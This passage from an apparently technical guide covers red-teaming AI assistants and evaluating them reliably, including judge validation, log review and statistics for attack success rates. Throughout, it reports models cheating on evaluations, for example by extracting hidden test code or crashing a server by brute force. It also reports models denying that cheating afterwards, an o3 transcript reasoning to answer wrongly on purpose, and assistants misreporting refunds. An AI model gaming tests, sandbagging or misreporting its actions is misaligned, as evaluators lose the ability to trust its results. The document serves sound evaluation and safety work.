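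Judges made different mistakes. In one case, an attack asked for two answers, and the model refused in the first and complied in the second, but the judge counted the whole reply as a refusal. In another, the model properly refused to help with hacking, but the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way to report problems, a requirement the tool had generated.

The developers have changed these tools a great deal since then. Brokman and colleagues tested version 0.2.2 of PyRIT, for example, so their figures are a poor basis for choosing a tool today. Their method of labeling a sample of replies by hand still works with any of these tools.

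### PyRIT on agents

The shop's assistant uses tools, so its actions matter as much as its text. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, examined whether PyRIT can test such systems. It set up PyRIT in a container with GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services as targets, and compared PyRIT's features with a guide to red-teaming agents it had written with the OWASP AI Exchange.

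The assessment rates PyRIT highly for sending attacks, holding conversations, scoring replies and keeping records. Its main criticism is that PyRIT has access only to the text a model returns. PyRIT can't observe which tools an agent calls or whether a false statement has stayed in the agent's memory, and it has no built-in way to test several agents working together. The shop's assistant, for example, might write that it can't give a refund after its tool has already paid one, and a scorer that reads only the reply would record a refusal. The assistant might also claim to have paid a refund that never went through. To catch either error, the test team has to compare the transcripts with the refund system's records.

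The Cloud Security Alliance also gives its conclusions as percentages, such as 80% support for prompt-level testing of agents, 40% for checking the whole system's behavior and 30% for reporting. It doesn't explain how it calculated them, so they're best read as the assessors' impressions.

An appendix lists the target as refusing 18 of 20 prompts meant to plant false memories and 19 of 20 requesting misuse of tools. These figures probably just illustrate the layout, and they should not be cited as evidence that the model is safe. They appear under a heading for the expected output format, and the next steps include running the test plan. The judge is also supposed to answer only "yes" or "no", yet both sets of results include an "ambiguous" reply.

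Some of the criticism may also be out of date. The assessment finds no official library of attack patterns and no automatic reports, but Microsoft's documentation describes ready-made scenarios and printed results. The association seems to have used an older version, since the test scripts store their data in DuckDB, which Microsoft's overview no longer lists. A team using version 1.1 should check whether PyRIT can now record tool calls.

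### What the team still has to add

A large catalog of attacks may still miss the people a company has reason to worry about. The people most likely to cause the shop trouble are customers who want money back and people who have obtained someone else's order number. The team has to turn those cases into objectives for whichever framework it uses. Hundreds of prompt converters won't help if they only reword requests for malware. Tags from a security standard don't solve the problem either. Dreadnode assigns them based on the goal and type of attack, so a tag shows which category a finding belongs to, but not how thoroughly the team tested that category.

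Someone who knows the business should judge how severe a finding is. Dreadnode's platform calculates severity from the category of the attack's goal and how fully the model complied. In the Llama Scout study, it rated a job advertisement with gendered language "High". That rating may be right for a recruitment company, but the same advertisement may matter much less to a shop, where even a partial leak of customer addresses would be serious.

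Someone also has to find the cause of each failure. Strands Agents, another framework with red-teaming functions, advises users to read the conversation first and confirm that the judge was right. The cause may be a missing instruction, a tool with too much authority, or a filter that rewording can bypass. A clearer system prompt might be enough if the shop's assistant only promised a refund, but if it paid one, it is safer to make the refund tool reject every request that breaks the policy.

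After the repair, the team has to run the attack again. If the attack is a single prompt, an evaluation harness can resend it as often as needed. A recorded conversation is harder to repeat, because the repaired assistant may answer the first message differently and the attacker's second message may no longer make sense. The team then has to rerun the attacker several times with the same objective, model and turn limit, since an attacker that fails once may succeed on the next try.

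## Checking the logs before trusting the score

An evaluation can finish without an error message and still produce a wrong score. When an agent fails a task, the log may show only "incorrect", even if the agent refused or a program it needed was missing. An agent that passes may have found the answer on the internet. The transcripts usually contain enough evidence to tell these cases apart, so a team should look through them before reporting a result.

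### How a finished run can give a wrong score

Faults in the test environment often make a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10 percent just by installing missing Python packages. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent.

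Kirgis and colleagues also checked τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark that resembles the shop's situation. An airline customer service agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and has to follow a written policy. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. The usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

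The corrected figure could still be too high. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and they told their judges to look for faults only in failed runs. That method finds tasks where good work is marked as a failure, but it misses any where bad work passes.

An agent that refuses a task can also look unable to do it. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. If the filter ended those attempts, the second agent could have scored at most 70%, however good it was at hacking. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and two made a tool call in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

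Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, but they are part of the result when the evaluator is testing how the released product responds to a criminal. The shop wants its assistant to refuse forbidden refunds but still tell honest customers where their parcels are.

Shortcuts usually push a score up. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched its old logs for them. In one task, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. CAISI found that it instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server went down, and the scorer counted this as a success. CAISI found successes that depended on cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from the benchmark containing this task, and in at least 0.3% of the logs from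 Cybench, a set of hacking challenges whose solutions are often online.

The reviewer has to check the model's actions, such as commands and web requests, because the model may not admit to cheating. In AISI's cyber evaluations, every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

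A model that recognizes a test may do badly on purpose. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalized for doing well. Small details can reveal a test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. The shop's test orders could give a similar clue if every customer has the surname "Test". A reviewer can search the transcript for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't prove that the model was unaware.

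Even a correct overall score can hide the failure that matters most to a company. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the sound τ-Bench tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the policy on the 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but the difference would matter to a shop choosing between the two models.

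### The seven-step procedure

In April 2026, researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do) and other organizations published a procedure for checking logs, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). The steps are to define the purpose, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a log scanner, validate it and use the results. A log scanner is a program or language model that searches transcripts for a defined pattern after the run. The researchers illustrate the steps with an evaluation of their own.

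The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust a Cybench result. The benchmark has 40 challenges in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or examining files. The researchers ran each challenge 10 times, for a total of 400 attempts. They allowed the agent up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with unlimited time and guesses, so these limits were unlikely to cause a failure.

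To prepare the logs, they collected runs from several models in a database, removed empty and incomplete ones, and checked that each model had the same number of attempts. They report 1,247 transcripts from 4 models and 15 challenges, which doesn't match the 40 challenges described earlier. A team should record how many runs it removes and why, because the crashed runs may be the ones with broken tools.

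The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined an important step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that it missed others, because the models refused in many different ways and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

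Dubois and colleagues also suggest where to look when nothing seems wrong. Successes with very few steps may be shortcuts. Attempts that end close to a limit, or a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, may point to a problem with the tools.

The researchers could now ask whether refusals had caused the failures, and list the signs of refusal. Some refusals are explicit, but in others the agent changes the subject or does something irrelevant.

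**The scanner.** They had a language model read each transcript and choose one of four categories:

- no refusal: the agent makes a serious attempt at the task;
- partial refusal: the agent refuses at some point but makes real progress;
- indirect refusal: the agent avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal: the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The scanner had to read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried it on 10 transcripts, then on 10 more. Early on, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the context in its prompt. The researchers recommend asking a scanner to explain its decision before giving a label and to cite the messages it relies on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

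*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, which draws on CAISI's own search for cheating, advises starting with an oversensitive scanner, because people can remove false alarms but won't see what the scanner misses. The scanner became much more reliable when CAISI gave it the intended solution to each task. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the finished system, in which several models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and an average of at least 5 counts as a detection.

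To validate the scanner, a researcher labeled 400 transcripts by hand for comparison. The scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting any refusal, where F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number with a maximum of 1. It chose correctly among all four categories 99.0% of the time, which would be about four mistakes in 400.

These figures probably make the scanner look somewhat better than it is. Only one researcher did the labeling, because the team considered refusals fairly objective. While reviewing the results, the team found agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. Examples used to improve a scanner no longer test it independently, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping some back for a final test. It's also unclear which model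 the figures describe, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner but then give the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that refusals probably affected the outcome, and they chart the number of refusals for each model. But they don't publish a corrected score, so their example doesn't show how large the effect was.

Suppose a model solves 120 of 400 tasks, or 30%, and 40 of its failures are refusals. Excluding the refusals, the score is 120 of 360, or 33%. If the model could have solved every task it refused, the score would be 40%. To find out where between 30% and 40% its ability lies, a team has to rerun those 40 tasks with a prompt or model version that doesn't lead to refusals. Until then, it can report the 30% score with the number of refusals.

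### Validating a judge

Any judge needs the same kind of check, whether it scores replies during a run or searches transcripts afterwards. Suppose the shop wants to validate the judge that scored build A. The judge marked 60 of the 1,000 replies as successful attacks and the other 940 as failed.

A simple random sample of 100 replies would contain only about six that the judge had flagged. The team should therefore draw a stratified sample, taking flagged and unflagged replies separately. For example, it could take all 60 flagged replies and a random fifth (188) of the others. To compare builds, it also needs a sample from build B, because the judge may make different mistakes there.

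The people who label the 248 replies shouldn't see the judge's decisions or know what result the team hopes for. Flagged and unflagged replies should be mixed in random order. Otherwise the labelers may defer to the judge on difficult cases.

Suppose they find that one of the 60 flagged replies was harmless, and that 2 of the 188 unflagged replies were successful attacks. Since the team read only a fifth of the unflagged replies, those 2 stand for about 10. The estimates for all 1,000 replies form a confusion matrix, a table that compares the judge's decisions with the human labels:

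| | People: attack succeeded | People: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: attack succeeded | 59 | 1 |
| Judge: attack failed | about 10 | about 930 |

Kirgis and colleagues published the counts for a real judge, GPT-5, which they used to find faulty tasks in τ-Bench. It flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also 12 of the 25 they considered sound. The usual error measures show how different the two judges are:

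| Measure | Meaning | Shop's judge | GPT-5 on τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are real cases | 59 of 60 (98%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Recall, also called sensitivity | Share of real cases that the judge flags | 59 of 69 (86%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Specificity | Share of other items that the judge leaves unflagged | 930 of 931 (99.9%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 989 of 1,000 (99%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

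Accuracy is not very informative when real cases are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would be right on 93% of the shop's replies. Precision also depends on how common real cases are. If only 50 of 1,000 tasks were faulty, a judge with GPT-5's recall and specificity would flag about 46 of the faulty tasks and 456 of the sound ones, so more than 90% of the tasks it flagged would be sound.

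GPT-5's errors had limited effect on this study because the researchers checked each task themselves. But they had already seen the judges' first results when they labeled the tasks, so the agreement between people and judges may be overstated.

#### Why the unflagged replies matter

Reading the 60 flagged replies is enough to calculate precision. To estimate recall, the team also needs to read a sample of the unflagged replies and scale up the number of missed successes it finds there. Using the raw counts of 59 successes found and 2 missed would give a recall of 97% instead of 86%.

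The estimate of 10 missed attacks is uncertain because it is based on only 2 found in a sample of 188. The true number among the 940 unflagged replies could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to a little above 30, which puts recall between about 64% and 97%. The team can narrow this range by reading more unflagged replies. It can also use the error rates to correct the attack success rate, a calculation that belongs with the summary numbers.

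Even a large random sample may contain no examples of a rare behavior. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and then checking what it finds for cheating. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds.

#### When people disagree

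One careful person can decide whether a tool call returned an error, but several people should label anything less clear-cut, such as how harmful a reply is, and the report should include how often they agreed. A team at Amazon that had also checked the 50 τ-Bench tasks by hand agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them (82%).

Two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, removes this chance agreement:

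kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One team flagged 25 tasks and the other 24, so they would have agreed on about half of all tasks by chance. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. The same calculation for GPT-5 and Kirgis's team gives 0.44. With three or more raters, a team can use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

The disagreement between people also limits what anyone can conclude about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis's team on 80% of the tasks, nearly as often as the Amazon team did. Some of its apparent errors may be due to an unclear definition of a faulty task. The shop should read its own disagreements for the same reason, and reword its scoring rule wherever they show it is unclear.

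The team has to validate the judge again after changing the scoring rule, the prompt or the judge's model. Dubois and colleagues settled on labeling a quarter of their data, but they list how many labels are enough as an open question.

#### Is it worth the cost?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that if a second judge checks the first, a third must check the second, and so on. They reply that finding a defined behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still review transcripts competently. This is plausible for refusals, but their own results for faulty tasks are less encouraging. In practice, people do the final check by labeling a sample.

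A second objection is that reading million-token transcripts with a leading model is expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues believe that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs, though they don't measure this. More runs wouldn't have repaired the 25 faulty airline tasks, so they would only have made the wrong score more precise.

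### Inspect Scout and Docent

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that Meridian Labs developed with AISI. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that it has ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and commands that don't exist in the test environment. The tool can read transcripts from Inspect and from other sources, including LangSmith, MLflow and Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

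The shop could write a scanner for its question in a few lines of Python and run `scout scan` on its log folder. The model that reads the transcripts can differ from the one under test, and AISI advises setting it explicitly. Users can label transcripts in Scout's interface or supply a CSV file of labels, and Scout compares the scanner's answers with those labels.

Scout makes it easy to run a scanner, but a scanner still needs a precise question. Meridian Labs gives a short example that asks whether a conversation contains "any reward hacking", and warns that this isn't a good prompt for detecting it. Long transcripts are also difficult because language models tend to overlook things in the middle, and splitting the transcript can separate a suspicious command from the instruction that allowed it. Some models also refuse to analyze a transcript with harmful content, so the team should check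 for missing answers.

Docent, from Transluce, is more useful when the team doesn't yet know what it is looking for. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and a language model searches the transcripts for it. Transluce's *Search and clustering* walks through an example in which the user selects failed runs, searches for faults in the agent's environment, and has Docent group the results to find the most common ones. Transluce also offers an assistant that answers questions about a collection of runs, and a tool that turns a loose idea such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure for a judge.

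For more elaborate analyses, a coding agent writes Python scripts that a person can read, edit and run again. An auditor can check a saved script more easily than a chat with an assistant. Transluce used such scripts to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

Docent's groups are a good source of hypotheses, but the number of transcripts in a group isn't a reliable rate until someone has validated the search. The GPT-5 judge that ran in Docent flagged 12 sound airline tasks even though it had a detailed five-step procedure. Better software also won't settle what counts as a behavior such as sycophancy. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann points out that even people find it hard to agree on a definition. Since Docent lets users make their results public, the shop should check the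 permissions before uploading transcripts that contain customer details.

| | Inspect Scout | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Running a defined scanner over many logs | Exploring logs and developing a definition |
| Main way of working | Python code and a command line, with a viewer | Searches and questions in ordinary language, with scripts for larger analyses |
| Human labels | Built-in comparison with a validation set | Labeling of runs, and help with refining a judge |
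| What the team must add | A precise question and a labeled sample | A check that the results it finds are real, including a sample of what it didn't find |

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

Log review can change a result so much that the headline score is misleading without it. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model works.

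METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
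|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

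Even the 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead based its judgment that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

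OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any of its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Some press coverage handled the uncertainty well. eWeek put the main problem in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that figure could reasonably take it as a ranking of the two models. To prevent this, the first sentence about the result should include the range of estimates, from about 11 to more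 than 270 hours depending on how cheating counts, and METR's view that none of the figures is reliable.

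## Computing summary numbers that hold up

Like METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attack success rate depends on the counting rule. The rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = attempts that succeeded / attempts that the scorer could score

Build A's success rate is 60 / 1,000, or 6%, if an attempt means one reply. If an attempt means one prompt with all its repeats, and counts as a success when any reply succeeds, the same replies give 30 / 200, or 15%. A ten-turn conversation can also count as one attempt or as ten. The report should spell out the fraction, for example "60 of 1,000 replies to 200 prompts".

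### What counts as a success

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) scored the same attacks under two rules. They tried seven harmful goals on each of six models, making 42 attacks per run, and did three runs with identical settings. A panel of three language models checked whether each reply was complete, whether it contained real values instead of placeholders, and whether it was specific enough to act on. An attack succeeded under the lenient rule if the reply met at least one of these requirements, but under the strict rule it had to meet all three.

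| Run | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| B | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
| C | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |

A reader who saw only the lenient rate would conclude that nearly every attack produced something usable, although between a fifth and a third of them produced only part of it. The strict rate also moved by 12 points between runs although nothing had changed, which is unsurprising with 42 attacks.

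The shop could also use two rules, one that counts any promise of a forbidden refund and one that counts only refunds the assistant paid. It has to write both down before the run, or somebody will be tempted to choose the one that gives the better number.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an unknown probability. To define that probability, a team has to specify what counts as success, which population of attack goals its prompts represent, and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each test measures its own probability accurately. In their medical analogy, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Neither a larger sample nor a confidence interval would fix that mismatch.

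### Repeated attempts and hit@k

A customer who wants a forbidden refund can send the same message until it works. Hit@k measures that risk for k attempts, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with n replies, c of them successes, the formula is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k replies that contain no success.

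For each of the 30 prompts that broke build A, n is 5 and c is 2. There are 10 ways to choose two replies from five, and 3 of them miss both successes, so hit@2 for such a prompt is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The other 170 prompts score zero, so the average hit@2 over all 200 is 30 × 0.70 / 200, or 10.5%. With k = 5, all five replies are chosen, including both successes, so hit@5 is 30 / 200, or 15%. Hit@1 is again 6%.

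It is tempting to work out the five-attempt figure from the 6% alone, as 1 − 0.94⁵, which gives 27%. That calculation assumes every prompt has the same 6% chance of working, and build A's replies contradict this. The same 60 successes could give very different results depending on how they fall:

| How the 60 successes fall | hit@1 | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 prompts, 5 successes each | 6% | 6% | 6% |
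| 30 prompts, 2 successes each (build A) | 6% | 10.5% | 15% |
| 60 prompts, 1 success each | 6% | 12% | 30% |

The first pattern, in which the same 12 prompts fail every time, is the easiest to fix because the engineers know which prompts to work on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise argues that a team can target an AI agent's failures if they always hit the same tasks, but not if they hit different tasks in each run. The Princeton researchers run every task five times and recommend reporting the variation for each task along with the average.

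A model's settings can change how much success rates vary between prompts without changing the average. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model many times, the average success rate of single replies stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the chances of success for individual prompts differed much more from one another.

garak always reports hit@k with k equal to the number of replies each prompt received, and adds hit@1 by default. At the full number of replies, the measure is simply the share of prompts that worked at least once, which tends to rise as a team collects more replies. A hit@5 from one scan and a hit@10 from another aren't comparable. Neither covers an attacker who rewords the message after each refusal, who may do considerably better.

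### How uncertain is the 6%?

Repeating the test with five new replies to each prompt would probably change the rate slightly, while using 200 new prompts might change it a lot. The method used to compute a 95% confidence interval captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, if its assumptions hold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the prompts are a random draw from a much larger set of possible prompts, and the true value is the average over that set.

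The simplest calculation treats all 1,000 replies as independent. The standard error is the square root of 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000, or 0.75 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 4.5% to 7.5%.

But the replies aren't independent. A prompt that has worked once on build A is far more likely to work again than a prompt picked at random, so five replies to it contain less information than replies to five different prompts. The remedy is to group by prompt:

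1. Average the five replies to each prompt. This gives 30 values of 0.4 and 170 values of 0.
2. Take the standard deviation of the 200 values, which is 14.3 points.
3. Divide by the square root of 200. The standard error is 1.01 points.
4. Multiply by 1.96 and add and subtract the result. The interval is 4.0% to 8.0%.

Inspect's built-in standard error should match the grouped figure, because it uses one value per prompt. A team that exports the 1,000 rows and calculates the error itself can easily get the ungrouped figure. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes grouped and paired intervals from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM output.

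The right group may be larger than a prompt. If the shop's 200 prompts are rewordings of 40 basic tricks, the team should average the results for each trick. Miller compared grouped and ungrouped standard errors on real model results. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the grouped error was three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The shop's ungrouped figure is 26 percent too small.

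#### More prompts or more replies?

A little under half of the variation among build A's 200 averages comes from randomness in the replies. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which more replies can't reduce. If the shop collects another 1,000 replies, five for each existing prompt, the interval narrows from 2.0 points on either side to about 1.8. If it instead writes 200 new prompts of the same kind and collects five replies to each, the interval narrows to about 1.4. Even unlimited replies to the old prompts would leave it at about 1.5.

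Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. Doing so makes the model behave differently from the one customers use, and may only move the variation from the replies to the prompts. In his example of a true-or-false test, temperature zero removes all randomness from the answers but triples the smallest variance the test can reach.

These formulas work poorly when successes are very rare. If a third build had no successes, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for proportions, gives 0% to 1.9% if the team counts each of the 200 prompts once.

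### What 100 identical runs show

Agent tests are expensive, so teams often run each task only once or a few times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how much this matters. He had four models, all now old, attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each, with the same instructions and control program. A run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three services on the server. The Wilson intervals in the last column are calculated from his counts.

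| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51% to 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46% to 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18% to 34% |

With one run per model, Gemini would beat Qwen in about 64% of comparisons, tie in 33% and lose in 4%. Claude and GPT-4o-mini, with one run each, would tie about half the time, and each would win almost equally often in the rest. Earlier studies of this kind typically used between 1 and 10 runs per model, according to a survey that Erdem cites. Even with 10 runs, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

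An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and an earlier draft of the study recorded the error messages as safety refusals. Those 39 runs account for all of Claude's failures, so its success rate is 61% of the runs that started and 100% of the runs that the outage didn't interrupt. The 100% may be too high, because slow runs have more time to hit an outage and be excluded. The comparison between models is also flawed because Claude ran at temperature 1.0 and the others at 0.3, which Erdem discovered only when he audited the code.

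All 400 runs used one server, so the intervals describe only how these models would do against that server again. A different server could reverse their ranking. Erdem's design is equivalent to collecting 100 replies per model to a single prompt in the shop's test.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the calculations have taken the judge's decisions as correct. If the team knows how often the judge errs, from a sample that people have labeled, it can adjust the rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways in which a reply can end up flagged:

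observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge flags, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, Build A's corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.87, which is about 3.4%. About 34 of 1,000 replies would be real successes. The judge would correctly flag 31 of them and wrongly flag 29 other replies, for a total of 60.

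The judge that the shop validated by hand had a lower sensitivity, 0.86, but a specificity of 0.999. Correcting the same 6% with those figures raises it to 6.9%, while correcting for the other judge's errors nearly halves it, even though both judges would look respectable in a report.

False alarms affect hit@k even more. If its errors were independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would flag at least one of five replies for about 14% of prompts on an assistant that never fails, which is nearly the 15% that build A got.

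#### When the correction is too uncertain to use

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used almost the same figures for a judge that decided whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge was right on 61 of the 70 pairs that people had labeled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labeled different, so its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968.

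With 94 examples, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. If the shop's figure of 0.97 came from a sample of that size, the corrected rate for build A could be anywhere from 0% to about 5.5%, before counting any uncertainty from the prompts. The shop would need several hundred labeled harmless replies to narrow that range much.

A proper interval includes both kinds of uncertainty. The study of AI reviewers used a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from its existing data. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. The shop could do the same with prompts in place of papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*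 (2025) gives a formula for such an interval and a method for choosing which replies people should label to narrow it.

If the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. That zero doesn't mean the system is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags.

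The correction also becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. When the sum is exactly 1, the judge flags real successes and harmless replies equally often, so its flags provide no information about the true success rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers another method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels. Suppose people find 5% successes in a random sample, while the judge flags 7% of that sample and 6% of all replies. The simplest form of the method subtracts the one-point difference between the judge's rates from the human figure, giving 4%. The full version adjusts by a fraction of that difference, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

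### Comparing build A with build B

Build B's rate is 4%, 2 points lower than build A's. With results grouped by prompt, build B's interval is 2.3% to 5.7%, which overlaps with build A's 4.0% to 8.0%. Both builds received the same 200 prompts, and separate intervals don't account for this, so the overlap is a poor basis for concluding that the difference could be luck.

If the two builds had received different prompts, the team would combine their standard errors, 1.01 and 0.85 points, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The difference would then have a standard error of 1.32 points and an interval of −0.6 to 4.6 points, so build B could plausibly be slightly worse than build A.

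A paired comparison first subtracts build B's average from build A's for each prompt. On 190 prompts the difference is zero because both builds failed equally often. On the other 10, build A averaged 0.4 and build B averaged 0. The standard deviation of the 200 differences is 8.7 points, the standard error is 0.62 points, and the interval is 0.8 to 3.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so the data support the claim that build B resists attacks like these better than build A.

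The paired interval is narrower because the builds largely fail on the same prompts. A list with many difficult prompts affects both rates in the same way, so the effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Miller expects some such agreement even between unrelated models, so pairing usually helps and has no downside. He recommends publishing the difference with its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.79 here.

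The whole difference comes from 10 prompts. If the developers read the successful attacks on build A and added an instruction against each one, those 10 prompts no longer represent attacks in general, and the interval is too optimistic. The team should keep some prompts that the developers never see.

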